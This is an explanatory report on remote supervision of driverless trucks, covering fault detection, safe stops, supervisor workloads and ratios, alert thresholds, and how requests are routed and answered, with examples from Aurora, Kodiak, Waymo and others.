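# Remote supervision of driverless trucks: alerts, periodic checks and the number of trucks per supervisor

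## What supervisors of driverless trucks do

Driverless trucks carry freight with no person at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving within stated conditions, including steering, braking, accelerating and responding to other traffic. Supervisors oversee the trucks from control rooms that may be hundreds of miles away. They answer requests from the trucks, deal with faults, check on trips periodically and send help when a truck stops. "Supervisor" is a general term, and employers use different titles for the job, such as "remote assistance specialist" at Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that hauls freight across the southern United States, and "remote assistant" at Bot Auto of Houston.

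The number of trucks one supervisor can look after depends on how often the trucks need human attention, how long each case takes, and how well the supervisor can keep track of several trucks at once.

### A trip from Dallas to Houston

Aurora's first driverless route runs along Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. The trucks travel between terminals, which are sites at either end of the highway where the company controls operations (Aurora, 2025).

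Somebody has to release the truck before departure. The ADS can drive only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times its developers designed it for. Whoever releases the truck therefore needs to know that the route and forecast are within those limits, and that the truck and trailer are fit for the road. The limits change as the software improves. Aurora's first software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving and the route to El Paso (Jacobs, 2026, *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*).

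On the highway, a supervisor may have nothing to do for a truck until it meets something unusual that the ADS cannot work out, such as a road closure, and sends a request. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's reply to questions from US Senator Edward Markey, describes what happens next. A specialist opens the remote assistance software, which starts recording the session, and offers information or advice. The ADS acts on the suggestion only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

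When a fault occurs, the truck does not wait for advice. Aurora's fault management system continuously checks the truck's condition and directs a minimal risk maneuver when it detects a failure. The maneuver brings the truck to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. Weather can end a trip in the same way. In 2025, before Aurora had validated its system for rain, a spokesperson told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that the ADS might determine it was outside its limits and pull over.

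Once the truck has stopped, the supervisor switches from advice to coordination. TheTrucker.com's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* (2026) reports that Bot Auto's remote assistants talk to police and first responders, confirm the truck's status, and give details of its cargo and route. They can also switch on the hazard lights and help to shut the truck down at an officer's direction. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) reports that Aurora designs its trucks to resume the trip without a repair crew when they can. For trucks that can't, the company is arranging help from firms that already serve conventional fleets.

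A human driver would also place warning triangles behind a stopped truck, but when the cab is empty there is no one to do this. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US trucking regulator, now allows driverless trucks to use beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency allowed this despite objections from safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Land Line reported in *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* in October 2026.

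People take over again at the destination terminal. In Aurora's arrangement with McLane, a food and grocery distributor, the ADS drives the highway leg between distribution centers and McLane's own drivers make the local deliveries, according to FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas*.

### What Level 4 requires of a supervisor

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system can control a car's speed and keep it in its lane, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever the system cannot handle something. A Level 3 system does the driving but relies on a person to take over when prompted. Aurora designs its trucks for Level 4, at which the system drives within a limited operating domain without relying on a person to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same without limits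 on the domain.

Descriptions of Level 4 differ on how much human help the system needs. Aurora describes a system that needs no human fallback. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) says that such a system is responsible for driving most of the time but will call for remote assistance when needed. Both descriptions can be right if safety never depends on that assistance. The ADS must then be able to reach a safe stop alone, and the supervisor helps the truck continue its trip.

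Interiano said Aurora has set itself a safety requirement that a missing answer from a supervisor should not affect the safety of the truck. If a truck meets this requirement, a slow answer only delays it, perhaps leaving it standing on the shoulder. But if some situation is dangerous unless a person replies within seconds, a supervisor with several trucks is a weak safeguard, since two of them may need an answer at once. The requirement is the right one, though stating it does not prove that every truck meets it in every situation.

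### Who notices and who controls

Two questions separate the kinds of remote supervision: who notices that a truck needs help, and who controls the truck while it gets help.

| Arrangement | Who notices the problem | Who controls the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | A person who watches the truck throughout its trip | The ADS, unless the person can also drive remotely |
| Event-driven supervision | The truck's own systems, which send a request or alert | The ADS, unless the person can also drive remotely |
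| Remote assistance | The truck's systems or a person | The ADS, which may refuse the advice |
| Remote driving | The truck's systems or a person | The person at the remote controls |
| Dispatch | Usually whoever is driving, who reports the problem | Whoever is driving |

The first two rows concern attention and the next two concern control, so a company chooses one from each pair. A supervisor might watch a single truck all day but be unable to steer it, while another might ignore a truck for hours and then, after an alert, drive it remotely around an obstacle. Job titles rarely make clear which of these a company means. Bot Auto, for example, describes its assistants as actively monitoring operations, which could mean watching each truck or watching a fleet display.

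In event-driven supervision, a person responds only to alerts and can cover many trucks, because a truck that runs normally takes none of their time. However, they cannot catch a silent fault, which the truck's own monitoring does not report, until it causes something that triggers an alert. Someone watching continuously may notice such a fault earlier, for instance by seeing a truck drift within its lane. Periodic checks are a compromise, since they catch some silent faults late and leave most of the supervisor's time free.

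The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body to which Aurora belongs, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023. According to Interiano's summary, a remote assistant may give an automated driving system (ADS) information or advice but may not perform the driving task, and the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion. In its reply to Senator Markey, May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, said its agents suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle has proposed. Its ADS can still reject, adjust or delay what the agent has chosen.

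Remote driving requires a better connection. May Mobility, which does not allow remote driving, reported a delay of roughly 100 to 140 milliseconds between its vehicles and its control center. At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels about 13 feet in 140 milliseconds, and it travels farther while the remote driver reacts to the video. The driver must also give the truck undivided attention. Aurora deliberately built its trucks without any function that would let someone outside steer, brake or accelerate them, so an intruder has no such function to exploit.

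Some actions fall between advice and driving. When a Bot Auto assistant switches on hazard lights or helps to shut down a stopped truck, the assistant acts on the vehicle directly but isn't driving it. An action is best counted as driving if it changes the truck's path or speed in traffic, as shutting down a moving truck would.

Aurora compares remote assistance to dispatch, the office work of assigning loads and passing instructions to drivers. The comparison fits in that neither dispatchers nor supervisors steer the truck, but it describes the rest of a supervisor's work less well. When a dispatcher tells a driver that a road is closed, the driver still looks at the cones and decides which way to go. A supervisor may have to interpret those cones through a camera because the ADS could not, while other trucks are on the road.

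### Why the number of trucks per supervisor matters

The supervision ratio is the number of trucks in operation per supervisor on duty, written 1:N. For example, if a company owns 30 trucks and employs eight supervisors, but has only 20 trucks on the road and two supervisors on duty, the ratio is 1:10.

With one supervisor per truck, the company has moved the driver's job to an office and saved almost no labor. But the truck can finish a long trip sooner than a person driving alone, because supervisors can change shifts without stopping it. Jacobs reported that Aurora's trucks cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours. A lone driver would need at least 25, because federal rules allow 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour rest.

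But staffing a desk day and night is expensive. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days a week and three, for an average of 42 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so each desk takes four employees, before allowing for breaks, holidays or illness. At a 1:1 ratio, a truck that ran nonstop would need four employees to supervise it.

Higher ratios spread that cost, with returns that shrink quickly. If a supervisor's hour costs the same as a driver's, and nothing else changes, a ratio of 1:N saves a share of 1 − 1/N of the driving labor:

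| Ratio | Supervisor time per truck-hour | Driving labor saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 60 minutes | 0% |
| 1:2 | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 1:10 | 6 minutes | 90% |
| 1:20 | 3 minutes | 95% |
| 1:50 | 1.2 minutes | 98% |

Going from one truck per supervisor to ten achieves most of the saving. Going from ten to twenty adds five percentage points and doubles the number of trucks that can call on the same person. The extra saving per truck from very high ratios is therefore modest, but it adds up across a large fleet. Aurora has said it expects 30,000 trucks on US highways by 2030. If all of them were moving at once, a ratio of 1:10 would require 3,000 supervisors on duty, while 1:50 would require 600. This calculation leaves out roadside crews, terminal staff and technicians, whose work does not shrink when a supervisor takes on more trucks. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting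 US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* names the expense of supporting driverless operations as one of the factors that will decide whether the trucks can compete on cost.

When a supervisor has too many trucks, some of the trucks' requests may go unanswered. If the ADS works as Aurora describes, those trucks pull over and wait, which delays freight and leaves heavy vehicles beside fast traffic. The supervisor may also give bad advice after switching from another truck, before understanding the new scene. The ADS can reject advice that it detects as unsafe, but it is less likely to catch wrong advice that looks feasible, such as directions into a lane that a road crew is about to close.

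### Where trucks run with nobody aboard

In late 2026, the clearest American example of long-haul trucks on public highways with no one in the front seats is Aurora's second-generation fleet. Lockridge reported its launch in July. The trucks, International LTs, began on the Dallas–Houston route, and Aurora plans to extend them to the rest of its network, which at the time had ten routes across the southern states. A roadside assistance employee sometimes rides in the back on longer routes, but a spokeswoman said in Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) that this person does not observe how the truck performs.

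Aurora's fleet is small and growing fast. The company planned to expand it from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026, according to Financial Express, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Land Line reported that in late October more than 20 new trucks had been built and were about to join the fleet. Aurora expected to reach a production rate of 20 trucks a week only in early December, which leaves little room for delay in meeting the target.

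Knutsson (2026) reported in *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs* that Kodiak AI, a competitor, runs trucks with no one behind the wheel on private roads in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. Its highway trucks still carried a safety observer between Dallas and Houston in late September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), although the company said that the observer was not taking control. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, kept to that date in NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and defined the goal as "no person in the cab".

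Weeks after Aurora began driverless service in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the front seat. Aurora's *updating our driverless operations* stated that the observer would not operate the vehicle and was not needed for safety. The observer's practical job was to help the truck get going again after it had pulled over. Paccar had not changed its position by July 2026, when its chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company did not yet plan to take people out of its autonomous trucks (Transport Topics, *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*, 2026).

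"Driverless" therefore does not always mean that the cab is empty. In May 2026, FreightWaves described Aurora's hauls for McLane as fully driverless, while Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published that month, still presented trucks without a "partner-requested observer" as a coming step. Aurora also claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles in October, but it had driven nearly 440,000 of them by the end of June, before the new fleet's launch. Those miles are useful evidence of how the ADS drives but weaker evidence about remote supervision, because on many of the trips a person was already in the cab to help when the truck stopped.

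## How a truck detects its own faults and stops safely

A supervisor can leave a truck unwatched only if it stays safe when nobody answers its requests. Developers therefore build trucks that detect their own faults and stop without help. The supervisor usually gets involved after the truck has slowed down or stopped on the shoulder.

### The time budget at highway speed

At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers 29 meters every second. If a supervisor takes 13 seconds to answer an alert, the truck travels about 380 meters, almost a quarter of a mile.

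That is close to the limit of what the truck can sense. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, the company's long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can track objects more than 450 meters away. The table shows how long a truck traveling at a steady 65 miles an hour has before it hits a stationary object in its lane, and when it must start braking to stop in time. It assumes that braking slows the truck by 3 meters per second every second, so a full stop takes about 140 meters.

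| Distance at detection | Time to impact | Latest time to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 450 meters | 15.5 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| 300 meters | 10.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 200 meters | 6.9 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 100 meters | 3.4 seconds | Too late to stop by braking |

If the truck keeps its speed while it waits, a supervisor's answer after 13 seconds comes too late even for an object 450 meters away. Many emergencies leave far less time, such as when a load falls from the vehicle ahead. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study of control rooms written for the nonprofit research organization MITRE, cites a meta-analysis of how quickly drivers take back control from driver assistance systems. The average was 2.72 seconds, with values from 0.69 to 19.79. Those drivers were in the vehicle with the road in front of them,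 whereas a supervisor has to assess the situation from a screen. The ADS must therefore deal with any imminent collision alone.

### From detection to notification

Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes the stages of the company's fault management system. The truck's components constantly send each other the results of health checks, and a failed check indicates a fault. The system then diagnoses the fault by rating its severity and its effect on driving, and selects a response, such as driving more slowly or pulling over. Aurora's engineers set these responses in advance for each kind of failure, but the system also considers the condition of the rest of the truck. The automated driving system (ADS) plans a path for the maneuver and follows it.

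Duvallet explains in *Fallback* that Kodiak's planning software produces two paths before any fault occurs, one for normal driving and one for a controlled stop. When the truck detects a serious fault, its controller switches from the first path to the second. The controller runs on a dedicated safety computer, and each truck is to carry two of these computers. This arrangement should allow the truck to stop even if the fault has disabled the planning software.

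Kodiak's system checks more than 1,000 components, including oil level, tire pressure, wiring and the driving software. Parcel and Postal Technology International reported that it does so ten times a second. At 65 miles an hour the truck moves only about 3 meters between checks, so the interval adds little delay, and whether the checks recognize the fault matters more.

Aurora and Kodiak both test their systems by creating faults on purpose. In a 2022 test that Aurora described, an operator in the truck cut off the data from the front center lidar. The fault management system traced the missing data to that sensor and classified the loss as a possible critical risk. The truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed down, found a wide enough shoulder and stopped there. Aurora said its trucks completed dozens of such tests a day. Kodiak runs similar tests in simulation and on a track, including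 on curves and near objects.

These tests are good evidence that a truck can stop safely once it has detected a fault. They are weaker evidence that it can detect faults, because a sensor that sends no data is easier to identify than one that keeps sending plausible but wrong data. Neither company's account gives the share of tests that failed.

The best place to stop is usually off the highway. Aurora has marked "preferred pullover" locations on frontage roads, where a stopped truck is less exposed to traffic and easier to recover. If the fault clears before the truck gets there, the truck continues its trip. If it clears after the truck has stopped, a supervisor has to approve the restart.

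Meanwhile, the truck notifies the control room. Aurora's trucks can report their health and location there, and they send a separate notice when they detect a collision. After a collision, the truck immobilizes itself once it has stopped, so that it cannot move while people are around it. The truck can carry out all of these maneuvers without waiting for a supervisor to read the message.

### Matching the response to the fault

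Stopping for every fault would leave many trucks on the shoulder unnecessarily, but driving on with a serious fault could cause a crash. The table groups faults under four responses. Aurora and Kodiak have publicly described examples but not a full list, so some entries are based on what a careful driver would do.

| Response | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and report | The truck drives as well as before | A dirty lens that washing clears; a sensor drifting within its limits |
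| Finish the trip with limits | The truck is safe at a lower speed | Light fog within the operating domain; a minor engine fault |
| Leave the highway | The truck can reach an exit but should not go on to its destination | A slow tire leak; a failed backup computer; weather outside the operating domain |
| Stop at once | Driving farther adds serious danger | A tire blowout; a brake failure; smoke; a collision |

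A truck that must stop at once usually pulls over first. After a blowout, for example, Aurora's truck is supposed to detect the damaged tire, check its other systems and pull over when it can do so safely. A truck stops in its lane only if it cannot reach the shoulder.

Sensor faults can fall into any of the four groups. Aurora's trucks clean a fouled sensor with high-pressure air and washer fluid in a fraction of a second. If cleaning does not restore enough visibility, the truck slows down or pulls over. Rudin and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for slow changes, such as a drift in a sensor's accuracy that is still within acceptable limits. Technicians could then recalibrate the sensor between trips.

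A failed computer is less urgent if another can take over. Aurora builds backups for computing, steering, braking, power and communication, among other systems. After a backup takes over, the truck may drive normally but has less protection against another failure, which is a good reason to leave the highway soon.

Backups help only if they do not all fail from the same cause. Aurora says the chance of such a shared failure is very small, but heavy rain or fog can degrade cameras and lidar together. Radar is less affected, but a truck left mainly with radar has lost much of its view. Rudin and colleagues cite two airliner crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which false data from a single sensor triggered an automatic flight control system. They therefore advise developers to give vehicles several overlapping kinds of sensor and more than one way to raise an alert.

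Brake faults can prevent the ADS from choosing where the truck stops. Heavy trucks use compressed air to work their brakes, and springs apply the parking brakes if the pressure falls too far. The springs prevent a runaway truck, but a large air leak can cause them to stop it wherever it is.

### What a driver would hear, smell or feel

A driver notices some faults without looking at any instrument. A driverless truck needs a sensor for each of these faults, or another measurement that reveals it indirectly.

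| Fault | What a driver might notice | What could replace the driver's senses |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tire | Vibration, a pull on the steering or a bang | Tire pressure and vibration sensors |
| Dragging brake | A burning smell, or smoke in the mirror | Wheel temperature sensors and rear-facing cameras |
| Air leak | Hissing | Air pressure sensors |
| Electrical fire | A smell of hot plastic | Smoke and temperature sensors |
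| Shifted cargo | A leaning trailer, or sway in curves | Suspension load and motion sensors |
| Loose strap or open trailer door | Flapping or banging | Door sensors and rear-facing cameras |

The trailer is the most likely gap in a truck's fault detection. It is a separate vehicle, often owned by a customer, and the tractor may pull a different one on the next trip. Sensors in the tractor do not automatically cover the trailer's tires, brakes or doors. Duvallet's examples of Kodiak's checks include no trailer or cargo faults, and Aurora's safety report explains which trailers the ADS can haul but not how it would detect a shifted load.

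Aurora's staff inspect trucks before and after trips at the company's terminals. An inspection can find a worn tire or a badly secured load, but not a brake that starts to drag 200 miles later. Human drivers miss such faults too, particularly at the back of a long trailer, where they can hear and smell very little. The truck should therefore be compared with what drivers actually catch, which is less than everything in the table. Until the truck has sensors for these silent faults, somebody else has to find them.

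### Losing contact with a truck

A truck that loses its data connection can still drive, because the ADS runs on board, but it can no longer receive advice or report that it has stopped. If it then develops a fault, it may be stopped on the shoulder while the control room still shows its last reported position on the highway. Supervisors therefore need to treat an unexpected loss of contact as an alert.

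Rudin and colleagues recommend using several cellular networks, or a satellite link as a backup. When the connection is weak, the truck can stop sending video and send only basic data, such as its position and condition. It can also choose roads with better coverage, using a map of signal strength that the fleet builds as it drives. If a truck loses contact and then needs help, the company must send people to find it. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora has plans for network disruptions but did not describe them.

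A truck that loses contact with its supervisor but has no other faults is generally safer if it keeps driving, because a gap in coverage may last only a few minutes and every stop on a shoulder carries some risk. Stopping every truck in the same gap would also leave several parked close together where supervisors couldn't contact them. The case for leaving the highway before a long stretch without coverage is stronger if the truck already has a fault.

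### Stopping before asking for help

Developers told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles request and receive remote assistance while completely stopped. This gives the supervisor time to study the scene and works reasonably well on a slow city street, but stopping may be unsafe on a highway. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a truck that needs advice at highway speed and would be at risk if it stopped suddenly before requesting it.

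One suggested alternative is a "soft stop", in which the truck sends its request early and slows down gradually while it waits. If no answer arrives within a safe time, it pulls over and sends another request from there.

Slowing down gradually gives a truck much more time to wait for an answer. If the truck detects an object 450 meters ahead and immediately starts slowing by 1 meter per second every second, after 13 seconds it is doing about 36 miles an hour and is still 157 meters from the object. It needs only 43 meters to stop at the braking rate used above, so an answer that would come too late for a truck at full speed arrives in time.

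Traffic behind a truck making a soft stop may still be doing 65 miles an hour and closing on it at almost 30. Sending requests to the supervisor early can also produce false alarms, because some problems disappear before the truck reaches them. Rudin and colleagues describe this trade-off in a study of aircraft collision warnings, in which pilots preferred ten minutes' notice to six. A soft stop is a good option when the truck can see the problem from far away and has little traffic behind it. The truck must also have a safe response ready in case the supervisor never answers, so that its emergency braking doesn't depend on a person.

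### Hazards after the truck stops

A minimal risk condition reduces risk but does not remove it. The worst place to stop is a live lane, where other drivers have to notice the truck and brake or change lanes. A shoulder is better if it is wide enough. The legal width limit for most US trucks is 8.5 feet, and a truck of that width stopped at the outer edge of a 10-foot shoulder is 18 inches from the traffic lane. Bridges and work zones often have narrower shoulders or none.

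Fog or other poor visibility that forces a truck to pull over can also make the stopped truck hard for approaching drivers to see. This is one reason for the truck to leave the highway when the forecast worsens, while its sensors can still detect the exit.

Warning triangles help because they stand well behind the truck. On a divided highway, federal rules call for the farthest one to be 200 feet back, a distance a car at 65 miles an hour covers in about two seconds. Beacons mounted on the cab are high and bright, and they start flashing without anyone having to walk along the road, but a hill or curve that hides the truck may hide them too.

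Regulators took several years to accept the beacons. Waymo, better known for driverless taxis, and Aurora applied in 2023 to use them. Each had tested its own version and concluded that it worked at least as well as warning devices placed on the road, according to FreightWaves' *Warning devices for stopped trucks to go by wayside?*. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) turned them down because they had not supplied enough data, FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* reported.

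The agency changed course in October 2025 and gave Aurora a waiver (Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025)). A further waiver, from April 10 to July 9, 2026, was open to other companies that certified they met its conditions (FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026)). Aurora also applied for a five-year exemption. Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension* reported that the company suggested extending the exemption to trucks with human drivers. The waivers allow the use of beacons but do not establish how well they work in fog or beyond a curve. Crash and near-miss records for stopped trucks would be better evidence than the companies' own tests.

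Warning lights on driverless trucks can confuse first responders because developers give them different meanings. On Aurora's trucks, amber lights that flash out of step with each other mean that the truck is immobilized and first responders may approach. In Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan*, flashing beacons on a stopped truck also mean that it cannot move. But PlusAI's *First Responder Interaction Plan* defines a flashing amber light as a sign that the ADS is engaged. A police officer who has learned one company's signals could therefore walk up to another company's truck while it can still drive off. A single standard for these lights would remove this danger at little cost.

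Kodiak's control room sends a crew to a disabled truck and tells the police if the truck is a hazard to traffic. Both steps take time, and the truck stays exposed until they are done.

### When nobody answers

The time budget shows why Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when a supervisor does not answer. Whether a truck does so depends on several conditions.

To stop safely, the truck must detect that something is wrong. If it misreads a work zone without detecting the error, it keeps driving and sends no request, so a rule about unanswered requests does not protect it. Its steering, brakes, power and enough of its sensors must also keep working until it reaches a safe place. Aurora's backups make this likely after a single failure, but they cannot guarantee it after a collision or a sudden loss of air pressure.

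A truck also needs a safe place to stop. If a fault develops on a long bridge, the truck may have to either keep driving with the fault or stop in a lane. Developers can reduce this problem by mapping safe stopping places and limiting how far a truck may drive with each kind of fault. To test properly whether a truck can stop safely without a supervisor's help, they would have to inject faults where stopping is hardest and block the supervisor's replies.

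Even after a perfect stop, a truck may need a supervisor's approval to leave, so a late answer keeps it beside traffic longer. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the nearest lane, about 80 pass the truck during a five-minute wait and 1,000 during an hour. Slow answers can therefore add risk for other road users even when the maneuver itself meets the requirement.

Long waits are most likely when many trucks stop together. Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Greater Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (2026). Aurora has since validated its automated driving system for rain, fog and heavy wind, which should reduce weather stops. But a storm beyond the validated conditions could make every truck on a stretch of highway pull over within minutes, and they would all need the same few supervisors.

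## How an alert reaches a supervisor and gets an answer

In an extreme case, a storm stops many trucks at once, but on an ordinary day a request comes from one truck with a problem its software cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure. Aurora has published little about how its specialists handle these requests. Several robotaxi companies have described their own procedures, and most of the same steps apply to trucks.

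### One request, from trigger to log

Suppose a crash has blocked Interstate 45 and the police have set out cones that lead traffic onto the frontage road. The truck's map does not show the closure, and the cones don't follow the usual pattern of a work zone. The ADS detects the cones early enough to slow down but cannot tell which way to go, so it sends a request to a supervisor.

The message to the control room should identify the truck, give its position and speed, state the question and show how long the truck can safely wait. It can also include the truck's proposed answer, which here might be to follow the cones. Motional, a robotaxi company, said in its reply to Senator Markey that its vehicles send a proposed plan with their request.

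Software then ranks the request against any others and assigns it to a person. Tesla's remote operators watch a queue of requests from its robotaxis, but they can connect to a vehicle only when the software assigns it to them.

The supervisor now has to understand a scene they may never have seen. Rudin and colleagues recommend showing the most relevant information and a clear statement of the problem in one window. They describe a proposed workspace with six monitors and a touchscreen. The upper three monitors show live video from the vehicle, and the lower three show its technical state, the incoming requests and a map with nearby vehicles and road closures. The supervisor draws waypoints or a path on the touchscreen. The software can also bring up the right checklist automatically, as an airliner's display does when it shows an error.

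Even a trained crew can fail when alerts are poorly laid out. In the two airliner crashes that Rudin and colleagues discuss, alerts and indicators appeared all over the cockpit, and the pilots lacked the information they needed. This added to their workload and made it harder to react correctly in time.

In the road closure, the supervisor needs to see where the cones lead, what other drivers are doing and whether an officer is directing traffic. The supervisor then approves the truck's plan or suggests another.

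The ADS checks the answer before acting on it, because the scene may have changed. A truck that has slowed to 20 miles an hour still covers about 90 meters in ten seconds, so a path drawn on an old image may no longer fit the scene. May Mobility's software blocks commands that have expired. If the path is clear and the answer is still current, the truck follows the cones. Rudin and colleagues want the display to show clearly whether the vehicle has accepted the guidance or cannot carry it out safely. Otherwise, a supervisor might move on to another truck while the first is still stopped at the cones.

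The request should stay open until the truck has passed the closure. Aurora links each recorded session to the specialist's user ID and reviews recordings to improve its software and policies. If a crash happens during a session, Aurora's safety staff must analyze it. May Mobility stores its agents' proposals in the vehicle's log. A useful record includes the picture the supervisor saw and the time of each step, because without them an investigator cannot tell whether a bad answer came from the person, the connection or the display.

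Sending the data takes little of the total time. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer, so most of the wait comes from assigning the request, understanding the scene and entering a reply.

### Approval, input and request

Rudin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interaction by who proposes the action:

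| Interaction | What happens | Example at the road closure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The vehicle proposes one or more options, and the supervisor confirms or selects one | The supervisor confirms that the truck should follow the cones |
| Input | The supervisor supplies the missing information or path | The supervisor draws a path onto the frontage road |
| Request | The supervisor asks the vehicle to change what it is doing | The supervisor asks trucks farther back to leave the highway before the closure |

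Approval is usually the quickest, but it makes it easy to agree with a bad plan. Input puts more responsibility on the supervisor, who has to judge distances and directions through cameras.

A "request" in this sense goes from the supervisor to the truck, unlike a truck's request for help. Nothing prompts the supervisor to make one, so somebody has to notice the need. Rudin and colleagues say a separate team may handle these interactions. At the road closure, that team could mark the blocked section as an area to avoid, so that later trucks wouldn't need to request help there.

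The mix of questions changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after the company had improved how its vehicles change lanes and avoid obstacles, about 6% did. The fall in the total number of interactions cannot be calculated from these percentages. The change suggests that supervisors will see fewer routine questions over time and a larger proportion of unfamiliar ones, which may take longer to answer.

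### Assigned trucks and shared queues

A company can assign each supervisor a fixed set of trucks or send every request to whoever is free. A supervisor with assigned trucks can follow each trip and may already know about a road closure when a truck sends a request. With a shared queue, a request does not have to wait for one particular person, but whoever answers it usually knows nothing about the trip beforehand.

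Rudin and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which a small team shares a queue for its own set of vehicles. This arrangement suits long-haul trucks because they run on a few fixed corridors. A team that covers Dallas to Houston would learn where the shoulders are narrow, and when a second truck reached a closure, the supervisor who answered would probably have heard about the first truck.

Waymo's robotaxis share a pool of agents, who do not watch particular cars. Software matches each request with an available agent who has the right certification, since the work ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. After answering, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

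Waymo's cars often request help even when they could proceed without it. The automated driving system (ADS) keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

A count of requests is therefore a poor measure of an agent's workload unless it separates the requests that people answered from those that the ADS withdrew. A withdrawn request can still take up time if the agent has already started to study the scene. And if the ADS withdraws most requests before anyone answers, agents may learn to wait a few seconds before opening one, which would delay help for the vehicles that need it.

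### Missed faults and false alarms

Other alerts start with a measurement, such as the temperature of a wheel. Engineers choose the value at which the truck raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more real faults but produces more false alarms. Because serious faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even when the detector is accurate.

Imagine that a fleet makes 100,000 trips and that a brake starts to drag on 100 of them. The table uses invented detection rates to compare three thresholds:

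| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: detects 99% of faults, false alarm on 5% of healthy trips | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium: detects 90%, false alarm on 1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High: detects 70%, false alarm on 0.1% | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

At the medium threshold, the detector is right about 99% of healthy trips, yet 11 of every 12 alerts are false.

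The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed fault would do. A supervisor might dismiss a false alarm in a minute by looking at a rear camera, whereas a dragging brake can start a fire. That difference favors a low threshold, but a supervisor who has dismissed hundreds of false brake alerts may dismiss a real one too. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, warns that overloaded operators may end up more or less ignoring an alarm system.

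A second measurement can help more than a different threshold. Suppose the truck compares the hot wheel with its other wheels after each alert at the medium threshold, and this check confirms 90% of the real faults and 5% of the false alarms. The supervisor then receives 81 real alerts and about 50 false ones, which is more real faults than the high threshold catches and half as many false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two measurements fail for different reasons, but a broken temperature sensor that reads too high would make both give a false alarm.

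Engineers also need to stop one fault from producing repeated alerts. If a truck sends an alert when a tire's pressure falls below 90 pounds per square inch and clears it at 90, a tire close to that pressure can trigger the alert over and over. Clearing the alert only above 95 prevents this.

### One cause, many requests

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis froze and caused traffic jams, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to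 the congestion.

The agents were answering nearly the same question for one car after another. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its service was smaller. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, the company responded by refining the rule and giving its cars information about power outages so they could more decisively cross intersections where the traffic lights had lost power.

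A highway closure can cause many trucks to send requests about the same problem. If 20 trucks approach it within an hour, the control room should group their requests under one event, so that a supervisor can study the closure once and give all the trucks the same detour. But a wrong answer would then send all 20 trucks the wrong way. The supervisor should therefore watch the first truck complete the detour before sending the others, and set a time when the detour instruction expires.

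Grouping also helps when vehicles obstruct each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Remote assistance that treats each vehicle separately may struggle with such a jam, because one car has to move before another can. Trucks lined up on an exit ramp would present the same problem.

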